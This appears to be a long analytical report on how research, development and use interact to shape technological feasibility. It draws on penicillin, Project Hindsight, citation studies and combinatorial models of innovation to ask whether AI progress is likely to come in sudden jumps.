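# How research, development and application together determine what technology is possible, and what this means for forecasts of sudden jumps in AI

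## Three activities and three degrees of feasibility

New technology comes from research, development and application. Research produces new knowledge or methods, whether or not anyone has a use in mind. Development is the engineering that turns known principles into something that works reliably at an acceptable cost. Application, usually called deployment for AI models, means putting a technology to use, and it includes what people learn from users and from conditions outside the laboratory. Each activity changes what people can do next in the other two, so the range of things they can build keeps changing. Some forecasters expect AI systems to gain abilities in sudden jumps, while others expect continuous, though possibly very rapid, progress. Much of that disagreement is about how research, development and application interact.

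The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments follow when they count spending on research and development, draws the lines a little differently. It splits research into basic research, which has no particular use in view, and applied research, which aims at a practical objective. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. In one of the manual's examples, a chemist who studies a class of polymer-forming reactions is doing basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield a polymer with useful properties is applied research, and scaling the tuned reaction up from the laboratory bench is experimental development. In this report, "research" covers both basic and applied research. "Development" is wider here than the OECD's term, because the OECD counts only work that involves something new, and much of the work of making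 a thing cheap and dependable is routine. The OECD mostly leaves use out of its count, but if operational trials of a new military aircraft reveal a problem that calls for new experimental work, it counts that work as "feedback R&D".

### Degrees of feasibility

An implementable technology is one that engineers could build now with existing parts and methods. A near-term achievable technology rests on known principles, but some of its parts or engineering solutions are still missing. A longer-term conceivable technology is consistent with the known laws of nature, but nobody knows how to get to it from what exists today.

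These degrees are a working classification, not an official scale, and they apply only to a specific thing at a specific date. For example, we can classify the feasibility of making enough pure penicillin to cure one case of blood poisoning in 1935, but not the feasibility of "penicillin" in general.

The best-established scale of this kind comes from NASA. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin drew up a version with seven levels in 1974, and in the 1990s the agency adopted one with nine, which industry widely accepted. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists the levels and the evidence each requires. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, and the evidence is a peer-reviewed paper. At level 3 they have a proof of concept, at level 6 a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and at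 level 9 a system that has worked on an actual mission. A level applies to a particular design. The space shuttle's fuel cells were at level 9, but a proposed major improvement to them would have started again at level 1.

A technology can be feasible even when its readiness level is low, because the level records what somebody has demonstrated, while feasibility depends on what somebody could demonstrate with the means at hand. If all the parts of a device exist but nobody has yet put them together, the device may be at level 2 and still be implementable. When someone does put them together, the advance will look sudden to outsiders.

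Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, suggested a coarser scale, which she calls maturity, in an online exchange about AI forecasting. It runs from theoretical idea to proof of concept, then to beating the best existing methods in the laboratory, and finally to commercial product. Kosoy wanted to treat progress as a function of both maturity and time. Her example was deep learning, the method behind present-day AI, which she thought at the time had already overtaken its rivals in the laboratory but perhaps not yet in the market. She also doubted that commercial maturity is the level that matters for AI risk, since a system might become dangerous well before anyone could sell it.

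Both scales start once somebody has a definite idea to work on, so they give little help with what is only conceivable. For that, Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed what he calls exploratory engineering, which means working out what physical law permits, even if today's tools can't make it. His usual example is the rocket. In a passage in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that engineers in the early twentieth century lacked the metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminum structure, so they were confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit. According to a review on the website Fourmilab of one of Drexler's books, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had made the case by 1903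 without any idea how to build the engines, the tanks or the guidance system.

Exploratory engineering does not show when a technology will arrive. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a blog essay that otherwise admires him, makes this objection to his forecasts for atomically precise manufacturing. The physics is consistent with the technology arriving after a few centuries of growth at present rates, or after millennia if growth slows tenfold, and the essay finds no argument in Drexler for a sudden arrival. Several past successes of exploratory engineering, described in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014), support the objection. Alan Turing described the capabilities and limits of mechanical computers in the 1930s, several years before anyone worked out how to build them. Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that physical law allows the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica to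 fit on the head of a pin, and Israeli scientists fitted the Hebrew Bible into a smaller area in 2007. The first wait was a few years and the second was 48, and a forecaster could not have predicted the difference from physical law alone.

### Penicillin from 1928 to 1945

Penicillin passed through all three degrees in less than twenty years. In 1910 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich introduced Salvarsan, which showed that a chemical could attack the microbe that causes syphilis inside a living patient. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, notes that Salvarsan and a closely related compound remained the only such drugs against bacteria for 20 years, despite exhaustive searches. A drug that would cure ordinary blood poisoning was then longer-term conceivable, because nothing in chemistry ruled it out but nobody knew where to look.

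In September 1928, Alexander Fleming, a London bacteriologist, came back from holiday and found mold growing on one of his dishes, with a clear ring around it where bacteria had failed to grow. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes how he established that the "mold juice" killed a wide range of harmful bacteria and published in 1929. This was research, though partly by accident, and it made the drug near-term achievable. The principle was now known, but there was still no way to get the substance out of the broth, pure and in quantity. Developing one took longer than "near-term" suggests.

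Fleming's assistants tried to isolate penicillin, which was very unstable, and gave up in 1930, according to Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation. The biochemist Harold Raistrick produced only a crude extract. Senior doctors then advised him that it had no future as a medicine for humans, according to Time's *The First Was the Best*. For the rest of the decade penicillin was used mainly in the laboratory, where it let bacteriologists separate the microbes it killed from those it spared. That small application kept some interest going, and Fleming went on sending the mold to anyone who asked. Oxford University had a sample only because a professor there had wanted it for an unrelated test.

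Doubt and lack of effort seem to have mattered more than difficult chemistry in the ten years or so before anyone got further. The chemistry was hard, and one of the tools that the Oxford chemists eventually used, alumina column chromatography, was new at the time. But Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies to forecast AI, attributes the delay largely to experts' skepticism and disagreement about penicillin's chemical and therapeutic properties. Jain's *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination* quotes Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, as saying that the drug could have come ten years earlier "had there been ample effort". Bush was not neutral, since his own office had helped to organise the later effort, but the way the work restarted supports him. In the mid-1930s the sulfa drugs, which came out of the dye industry, proved that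 chemicals could cure common infections, and Gaynes credits them with ending the cynicism about such treatments. Then the war began, and *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* reports that delayed infection was killing more wounded men than the immediate damage from shells and bullets. So development was the activity missing during that decade, in good part because few people believed in the application.

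Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem in earnest at Oxford in 1939. Their team grew the mold in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, because animal experiments and trials on patients required up to 500 liters of filtrate a week. Norman Heatley extracted the penicillin from the filtrate into a solvent and then back into water, and Edward Abraham removed the impurities. In May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with lethal numbers of streptococci and gave four of them the extract. The next day those four were healthy and the others were dead, according to The New York Review of Books. The first patient, in February 1941, was a policeman with a life-threatening infection from a scratch. He improved remarkably within days, but the supply ran out and he died. Research and development had made penicillin implementable as an experiment but not yet as a medicine, since the Oxford process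 needed 300 glass flasks to yield one gram of powder, according to Jain.

Development on a much larger scale, mostly in the United States, closed that gap. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer fed the mold on corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and by late November 1941 he had raised the yield tenfold. Even so, by March 1942 the drug companies had made only enough to treat a single case, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*. The mold grew on the surface of its broth, but a factory needed it to grow throughout a deep tank, where Florey's strain produced only traces of the drug. The Peoria staff searched for other strains, and the most productive came from a moldy cantaloupe in a local market. Other laboratories improved it further with X-rays and ultraviolet light. Engineers at the companies then had to get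 sterile air into the tanks without filling them with foam, and to cool and stir the contents. Purification could lose up to two-thirds of the penicillin. Pfizer opened the first large commercial plant for the deep-tank method in March 1944.

Application also drove the work. Doctors at an army hospital in Utah successfully used penicillin to treat more than 200 soldiers with bone infections that sulfa drugs had failed to cure, and the US Army came to regard the drug as vital. In May 1943 the War Production Board gave selected manufacturers its highest priority rating. According to figures Jain quotes, monthly output rose from about 60 million units in May 1943 to 117,527 million in June 1944 and 646,818 million in June 1945. An average patient needed about a million units, so monthly production went from enough for some 60 people to enough for several hundred thousand. The price fell from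 twenty dollars per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents by 1949, according to the American Chemical Society.

### The linear model

A short telling of that history runs in a straight line from discovery to purification, factory production and use in patients. This is the linear model of innovation, in which research leads to development and development leads to use. Writers usually attribute the model to Bush's 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which urged the US government to fund basic research as the source of new products and processes.

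The attribution is doubtful. The historian Benoît Godin concluded that the model had developed in steps, in several academic communities. He thought it had lasted because official statistics sort spending into basic research, applied research and development. The historian David Edgerton argued that academics had created the model and that nobody in practice believed it. The OECD warns that the order of its categories does not imply a sequence.

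On a closer look, penicillin doesn't fit the linear model very well either. The first patient received the drug before anyone could manufacture it, and problems with production in tanks led scientists to search for molds again. Chemists didn't establish the molecule's structure until 1945, when factories were already producing trillions of units. The linear model is still worth testing because, if it were right, a forecaster could watch the research and expect products some years later, with development time as a warning period. Its best-known rival, the chain-linked model, adds paths from use back to development and research, and advances that follow those paths may come with less warning.

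### Jumps, speed and acceleration

"Sudden" progress in AI may mean any of three things. A discontinuity is a jump on a stated measure, and its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Fast but continuous progress has a high rate and no jump. Acceleration is an increase in the rate itself.

| Year | Discontinuity | Fast but continuous | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
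| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 125 |
| 3 | 180 | 160 | 145 |
| 4 | 190 | 180 | 170 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the discontinuous field, scores rise by 10 points a year, except that in the third year a single new system adds another 50 points, equal to five years of progress at the usual rate. The old rate then resumes. The fast field gains 20 points every year. In the accelerating field, the yearly gain grows from 10 points to 30. Anyone who ran the test only at the beginning and the end would see the same doubling in all three.

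Arguments about AI usually combine speed and acceleration. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on this distinction, takes its terms from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who describes AI as one more, faster step in hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve becomes extremely steep but has no breaks. The essay uses "discontinuous" more broadly than the definition above, for a sudden change in the rate as well as a jump in the level. A field that went overnight from 10 points a year to 30 would be discontinuous in the essay's sense, but under the narrower definition it would only have accelerated abruptly, because its level did not jump.

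Rapid growth in a technology's output does not always count as a discontinuity. Monthly penicillin output rose nearly 2,000-fold in the thirteen months to June 1944, yet Korzekwa notes that penicillin did not meet the narrow definition of a discontinuity that AI Impacts used in its survey of past technologies. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Doses made and deaths from infection would follow very different curves, and sulfa drugs had already begun to improve treatment.

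For AI, the distinction affects how much warning people get. Christiano expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, and he guessed that years would separate the two. If progress is continuous, people meet weaker versions of a dangerous system first and can learn from them, though acceleration leaves less time for this. A large enough jump could skip the weaker versions entirely. So the evidence has to show whether each interaction among research, development and application produces jumps in AI capability or only a faster rise, on which measure, and with how much warning.

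## How research, development and use feed one another

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the mechanical engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg described each path in the chain-linked model. They objected that the linear model has no feedback, so a failed test or a disappointed customer has no effect on the next design. They also thought it was wrong to start with research. In their view, most innovations begin with a design, often a new arrangement of existing components, and engineers turn to research when they get stuck.

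### The paths of the model

The central chain runs from a perceived market through design, testing, redesign and production to sale. Chemists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, so a substitute had poor commercial prospects. The Second World War then cut the supply of natural rubber and gave governments a strategic reason to pay for development. Costs fell as output accumulated, and the product kept a stable market after the war. Synthetic rubber had been achievable in the near term for about 25 years, but it was developed only when demand changed. The chain can also fail at the first step, when the perceived market does not exist. Thomas Edison's first invention tallied votes in Congress almost instantly, but several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted.

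Short and long feedbacks work differently, although Kline and Rosenberg count all feedback as one path. A short feedback links neighboring steps, as when designers revise their drawings after a test. How often they have to do this depends on how well theory can predict the result. In the 1980s nobody could predict combustion well enough to design a jet engine's combustion chamber from theory, so engineers started from the last design that had worked, built a new version, tested it and changed it. Kline and Rosenberg call this "guided empiricism". It was slow and expensive, and they stress that a team's effectiveness depends on how quickly it can repeat the cycle. Development took about two-thirds of American R&D spending at the time, and they thought it would have cost much less if science could have specified good designs directly.

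A longer feedback loop runs from users to the next design. Kline and Rosenberg's example is the first generation of jet airliners. Britain's Comet I entered service first, but American jets with much better performance soon won the market. Of these, Boeing's 707 did better than Douglas's DC-8, partly because it arrived earlier. Kline and Rosenberg suspect it mattered more that Boeing quickly corrected its mistake after misjudging the size and range airlines wanted.

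They put the British lead at about two years, but the Comet began carrying paying passengers in 1952, six years before the 707. They also leave out the two Comets that broke up in flight in 1954, which investigators traced to metal fatigue in the pressurized cabin. So the Comet's defeat is poor evidence about the value of listening to airlines. The 707 and the DC-8 make a fairer comparison, since both were sound aircraft competing for the same customers. But with only one pair, we can't separate the effect of responding quickly from that of starting early.

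When designers meet a problem they can't solve, they turn first to what people already know. Kline and Rosenberg describe an engineer who wants a car engine to run on a very lean mixture of fuel and air, for better mileage and less pollution. The fuel and air must then mix molecule by molecule, far more finely than conventional carburetors can mix them. The engineer looks for a known device that will do the job, then asks knowledgeable colleagues, then searches the published literature, then consults experts on turbulent flow. Research makes sense only if none of these provides an answer, because it costs more and takes longer than asking. In this case none did, and an inventor named M. R. Showalter then developed and patented a system, although the science needed to optimize it did not yet exist.

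Research that begins this way can extend beyond the problem that prompted it. While studying the flow of air over wings, Ludwig Prandtl had to invent a method of analysis that later grew into a branch of mathematics called asymptotic perturbation theory.

Research can also start the chain. Kline and Rosenberg give semiconductors, lasers, atom bombs and genetic engineering as examples. They call such cases rare but worth considering, because each created a whole industry or something close to one.

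The last path leads from products back to science. Some of the products are instruments. Pasteur's work depended on the microscope and Galileo's on the telescope, and in the 1980s Kline and Rosenberg expected as much from the CAT scanner. Other products help science by working in a way that nobody can explain. Steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked in 1824 how much work an engine could possibly get out of a given amount of heat. No existing theory could answer him. Carnot imagined an ideal engine with no friction and no wasted heat, and argued that its performance depended only on the two temperatures between which it worked, whether it used steam or anything else. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson developed his argument into the second law of thermodynamics. In modern notation, the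 largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

where both temperatures are in kelvin, counted from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C and gives off heat at 30 °C can convert at most 19 percent. With steam at 550 °C the limit is 63 percent. Engineers could now calculate how much room for improvement they had left, and they could see that a good part of it lay in running hotter, which was a problem for metallurgists. New alloys did let power stations run hotter and at higher pressure. Together with better boilers and turbines, according to Kline and Rosenberg, they cut the coal needed for a kilowatt-hour from seven pounds in 1910 to less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s.

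### Tracing technologies back to their sources

These cases show that every path exists, but not how much each one matters. In the 1960s two American agencies tried to find out by working backwards from finished technologies.

The Department of Defense ran the first such study, Project Hindsight. Teams of specialists compared each of 20 military systems, including the Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope, with an older system that did roughly the same job. They traced whatever was new back to "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. Each team had about three months per system, and none believed it had found every event. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, had already published the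 main results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Undirected science, which had no application in view, accounted for 0.3 percent, or about two events.

The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund undirected science, commissioned a rival study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES, published in 1968, covered the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. TRACES classed about 70 percent of the events it identified as "non-mission" research, which is roughly what Sherwin and Isenson meant by undirected science. Its history of ferrites, the ceramics used in early computer memories, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

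| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technologies | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| What researchers traced | Only what was new since an earlier system | Everything that led to the innovation |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Classification | One detailed scheme | Left largely to each team |

Critics usually fault Hindsight for its short time horizon, and they have a point. Isenson's own data showed that basic research aimed at a specific problem reached a weapon system after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, 70 percent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. So a study that looks back only two decades will miss most undirected science.

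But the horizon can't explain the whole difference. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission research, and a 20-year limit would leave 21 of those. Even if it left all 30 of the other events, non-mission research would still make up 41 percent of the remainder, compared with 0.3 percent in Hindsight and 9 percent there for science of every kind.

The rest of the gap must come from which technologies each study chose and how it sorted the events. Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous system, so it left out any theory that both generations relied on, such as Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. The innovations in TRACES were new kinds of technology, so they were probably closer to science, and TRACES stopped counting when each innovation was introduced, before most of the engineering improvements that usually follow. Counting events is also a crude measure of their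 importance, because the transistor counts as much as a minor change to a component.

Each agency reached a conclusion that favored its own budget. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, blames only the National Science Foundation, accusing it of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. But the Department of Defense was hardly neutral either. Its final report argued for continued funding by citing the finding that 95 percent of the knowledge in its weapons came from work it had supported, directly or indirectly.

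Hindsight's evidence on timing is more useful to a forecaster than either percentage. Sherwin and Isenson found that only about 10 percent of the innovations in a new system had existed when engineers designed its predecessor. They attributed the improvement to the combined effect of many innovations, so watching for a single breakthrough would have been the wrong way to anticipate it. Many of the events also came very late, with 41 percent of those for the Lance missile and 60 percent of those for Minuteman II happening after development had started.

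At least three projects, including Lance, went into development on mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed this to extrapolation, because designers were judging an advanced system by their experience with simpler ones. Kline and Rosenberg call the same trap a "false summit". An innovator solves one problem and discovers another behind it, as a climber reaches what looked like the top and finds more mountain beyond. So even the people closest to a technology may think it implementable when it is only near-term achievable.

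### Citations between patents and papers

Researchers can use citations to measure the link between science and invention without picking cases by hand. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones analyzed 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. In their measure, a patent that cites an article is at distance 1 from science. A patent that cites no article but cites a patent at distance 1 is at distance 2, and so on. They measured each article's distance in the same way, by the shortest chain of citations connecting it to a later patent.

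They found that 61 percent of patents had some link back to an article, and that 80 percent of articles with at least one citation had a link forward to a patent. Jones told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that the interaction was "much more widespread" than he had expected. Most of the linked patents and articles were two to four steps from the other side, which fits Kline and Rosenberg's claim that inventors draw mostly on stored knowledge, including what earlier inventors have already turned into devices. Direct links (distance 1) were uncommon, but the patents and articles that had them had markedly more impact within their own fields.

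A long chain of citations is weak evidence that an invention needed the science at the far end, since a patent four steps away from an article may not have depended on it at all. The measure also runs only from patents back to earlier research, so it can't detect a research program that someone started because a product had failed. It therefore tests only the half of the chain-linked model that the linear model shares, the path from research to invention.

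In a later study, *Not like the others*, Schaper, Arts and Veugelers matched companies' US biomedical patents to articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Inventions by scientists who had recently written top articles had more impact, and were more likely to be breakthroughs, than inventions by people who had published nothing. They also did better than inventions by scientists whose top articles were older. This supports the idea that people bring scientific knowledge into the products they work on, and suggests that the knowledge becomes less useful with time. It doesn't prove that the scientists made the difference, since companies with promising projects may find it easier to hire them.

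*New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (RAND, 2011) describes Project Retrosight, a later study that also traced the effects of research by hand. It followed 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke. After 15 to 20 years, clinical research had produced more benefit for society, and basic research had produced more benefit for other academics. This agrees with Hindsight, but both studies covered about the same length of time, so Retrosight doesn't show what basic research contributes after 30 or 40 years.

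### What the model can't predict

The chain-linked model can accommodate all of these results, including the ones that conflict. In *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation*, Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues (2014) accept the model as valid but note that different combinations of its parts yield many different stories. They also find it unclear whether the model can describe how innovation changes over the long run. The model's arrows don't show how large an effect is or how long it takes, so when a failure in use leads to new research, a forecaster can't use the model to estimate whether the answer will take two years or forty.

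The linear model's prediction that products follow research can be tested, and national comparisons don't fit it well. For much of the later twentieth century, the United States and Britain had the best records in basic research, while Germany and Japan did better technologically and economically. But these countries differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't show whether the model is wrong.

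Some economists think critics have been too hard on the linear model. Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2008) complain in *In Defence of the Linear Model* that it has largely become a straw man. In a later version (2010), they grant that some of the criticism is well founded but argue that a refined linear model can accommodate much of it. A person can accept that engineers learn from tests and customers and still think that the decisive opportunities come from science.

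That defense is most convincing for science-based industries such as semiconductors and biotechnology. Customers' complaints about vacuum tubes could not supply the physics needed to invent the transistor. Even the final Hindsight report, which helped make undirected science look unimportant, concedes that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented it. In these industries feedback may shape the product, but the science has to come first, so a forecaster who watches the laboratories will get a real warning.

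Kline and Rosenberg accepted that research starts some revolutionary innovations, but they argued that a discovery still has to go through design, and that the first version almost always has little economic effect until people have improved it, often with little or no new science. They thought that even drug development, which most people would call science-based, was still mostly guided trial and error. Hindsight also contains some evidence against a purely science-first account of the transistor. Many of the weapons depended on four areas of science: transistor technology, information theory, inertial guidance and rocket propulsion. Most of the research in all four was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were "acutely aware" of the problems that design engineers faced.

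The linear model seems right about what had to exist before the transistor was possible, but it leaves out much of why people looked for a better amplifier when they did. A forecaster needs to know both the state of the science, which limits the problems anyone can solve, and the problems engineers and users have run into, which affect which of the solvable ones get solved soon.

### How use changes what is achievable

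Before there were cars, people used petroleum mainly for lighting. The rapid growth of the car industry in the early twentieth century led refiners to develop new methods, and Kline and Rosenberg presume that it also led to more inventions in glass, rubber, steel and plastics. If electric cars had won the early market, refiners would have had much less reason to work on gasoline, and battery chemists would have had more reason to work on batteries. By 1930, people might have been able to build a different set of technologies, with the same laws of nature and much the same basic science.

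The Comet crashes had a similar effect on a smaller scale. To find the cause, engineers put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as flights would, until the cabin split. Later designers could work from the results. Engineers had long studied metal fatigue, but the fatigue life of a pressurized jet cabin became urgent only once airlines were flying such cabins every day.

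More than 85 percent of the technological events in Hindsight took place after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Hindsight studied weapons, where the same customer writes the requirement and pays for the research. The share is probably lower where the two are separate. Still, the finding suggests that nobody can tell from the science alone which technologies are achievable in the near term, because that also depends on what people already use and what keeps going wrong with it.

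This feedback makes rapid progress more likely in some areas than others. When a product spreads, many more people run into the same few problems, which attracts money and researchers, so several missing parts may be developed within a few years of one another. Each cycle still takes time, because people have to build the product, use it, notice its faults and fix them, although AI developers can do this much faster than aircraft makers. The feedback is therefore more likely to produce acceleration than a discontinuity, unless one fix supplies the last missing part of another technology. A technology that solves no current problem can remain achievable in the near term for decades, as synthetic rubber did, until circumstances change and people develop it quickly.

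## How existing parts determine what can be built next

Solving one problem sometimes supplies the last part that another technology needed. The economist W. Brian Arthur argues that all new technologies are combinations of existing ones. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, give radio as an example. In 1912 engineers built an amplifier from the triode vacuum tube and other existing circuit components. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and the oscillator helped make possible the heterodyne mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Engineers went on to combine these with other standard parts to build radio transmitters and receivers, and eventually broadcasting. But some parts don't come from existing technologies. Arthur and Polak accept that every technology ultimately harnesses some natural phenomenon.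 For example, nobody could have made penicillin by combining the drugs that existed in 1927.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things within reach at a given moment the "adjacent possible". He first used the term for molecules that do not yet exist but are "one reaction step away from the actual", as quoted in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023). In *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, Taalbi (2022) applies the term to innovations and divides them into those people have made, those they could now make by recombining what they have, and those still out of reach.

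Writers disagree about how many steps away a technology can be and still count as "adjacent". The Space Shuttle was many steps away in the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was still trying to invent rocketry, because it also needed digital computers and a reusable heat shield, and Goddard had neither. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) nevertheless places the shuttle in the adjacent possible of that time.

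A clearer way to classify technologies is to count their missing parts, which can be components, methods or skills. An implementable technology lacks no parts. A near-term achievable one lacks a few, and engineers know in principle how each could work. A longer-term conceivable one lacks many, or lacks some that nobody can yet name.

### Counting the missing parts

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, worked out how the number of buildable products grows as people acquire parts. Suppose that N kinds of part are possible, that people have n of them, and that they acquired these in random order. A product that needs s particular parts is buildable only if all s are among the n. The probability of that is

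P = [n(n − 1)…(n − s + 1)] / [N(N − 1)…(N − s + 1)] ≈ (n/N)^s

and the approximation is good when n is much larger than s. With 100 possible parts it gives these probabilities:

| Parts available | Product needing 1 part | Product needing 5 parts | Product needing 10 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

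The fifty-first part makes only another 0.3 percent of the five-part products buildable, while the ninety-first adds more than 3 percent. So even if parts arrive at a steady rate, few complex products can be built for a long time, and then large numbers become buildable.

Fink and colleagues checked this against 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A kitchen with only a third of the ingredients (127) could make 597 of the recipes, or about 1 percent. It could make a much larger share of the simple recipes than of the complicated ones. How useful an ingredient was also depended on how many others the kitchen had. In the small kitchen, cocoa appeared in 89 possible recipes and cayenne in 43, but in the full kitchen cocoa appeared in 4,801 and cayenne in 7,950. Cayenne tends to go into recipes with more ingredients, so it is of little use until the cook has most of the others.

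Using only the recipes possible in the small kitchen, Fink and colleagues correctly forecast that cayenne would overtake cocoa. They did much worse on the amounts, which they underestimated by more than half for cayenne and by more than two-thirds for cocoa, although the errors look modest on the logarithmic scale they prefer. A forecaster could probably use this method to see which parts will become important, but not to estimate how many products will follow.

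Technology has no complete recipe book, so nobody knows N. A field with 50 parts might have half of what it needs or nearly all. Parts don't arrive at random either, because engineers look for the ones they know are missing. They also may not arrive steadily. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) found that in US patents from 1790 to 2010, the introduction of new building blocks had slowed significantly, while inventors kept producing new combinations.

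### Circuits built from circuits

Unlike Fink's products, those in Arthur and Polak's simulation can become parts of other products. The simulated technologies are logic circuits, which turn true-or-false inputs into true-or-false outputs. The simulation usually starts with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both inputs are true. Arthur and Polak supplied a list of needs, which ran from simple negation to the addition of two 8-bit numbers.

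At each step the program picks up to 12 components and wires them together at random. It keeps a new circuit that comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit does, or that does the same job with fewer components. The program can then use that circuit as a single component in later ones.

Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computer time, the program had built circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder. When Arthur and Polak shortened the list of needs to those that lead up to addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as an 8-bit adder, so a program that tried functions at random would have had practically no chance of finding the adder.

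The program succeeded because simpler needs had led it to build useful intermediate circuits. One of these is the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the shortened list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It still had the NAND gate, which is enough to build an adder, but no remaining need led it to keep the circuits in between. Arthur suggests in *An Experiment in Evolution* that radar might likewise not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. If so, the people who use a simple technology pay for parts that a more complex one will need later.

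The circuits also arrived in clusters. Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, then the arrival of a key circuit, followed by a burst of others that used it. A full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders fairly soon afterwards.

New circuits also set off waves of replacement. When the program found a better circuit, it replaced the old one everywhere. Some of the old circuit's components then had no use and dropped out, and so did some of their own components. Most waves were small, but a few were large. Arthur and Polak compare these waves to the loss of carriage making and blacksmithing after the car replaced the horse.

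The bursts depend partly on the list of needs, which includes adders of several sizes, each a short step from the one before. When Arthur and Polak asked for arbitrary functions with no repeating pattern, the program often failed to find them. The program also got credit for circuits that only partly met a need, whereas a customer may pay nothing for a machine that half works. So stepping stones help when complex products reuse the solutions to simpler problems, and when someone wants the simpler products for their own sake.

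### The equation of the adjacent possible

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned Kauffman's idea into an equation. In the version that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, analyze, M(t) is the number of different things in existence at step t, and

M(t + 1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ α(i) C(M(t), i)

The sum runs from i = 2 to M(t). C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i things from the M(t) that exist, α(i) is the fraction of those combinations that yield something new, and μ is the fraction of existing things that disappear at each step. TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible".

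Suppose that nothing disappears, that there are two things to begin with, and that every possible combination has a 1 percent chance per step of yielding something new. Steel and colleagues analyzed a version in which new things appear one at a time, and in it the average wait for the next one is 1 divided by the rate at which new things appear:

| Things in existence | Combinations of two or more | Average wait for the next, in steps |
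| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | 26 | 4 |
| 6 | 57 | 2 |
| 7 | 120 | less than 1 |

Each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, so each wait is at most half as long as the one before. Going from two things to seven takes about 140 steps on average, and the number then becomes infinite in less than two more. The same rule produces both the almost flat part of the curve and the almost vertical part that follows.

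Someone who knew the rule could predict the date of the rise quite well. In an example by Steel and colleagues that starts with ten things, the rise comes after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. But someone who saw only the curve would get little warning. Cortês and colleagues studied a variant in which people mostly improve things one at a time and rarely combine them. Growth is exponential until the combinations take over, around step 210 in their example, and they found that the exponential period gives "essentially no warning" of what follows.

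Some kinds of evidence may help predict what will be built next. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signs of new combinations can appear in written language before the combinations show up in technological data. Taalbi found that the pattern of products Swedish firms had already made carried information about what they would make next.

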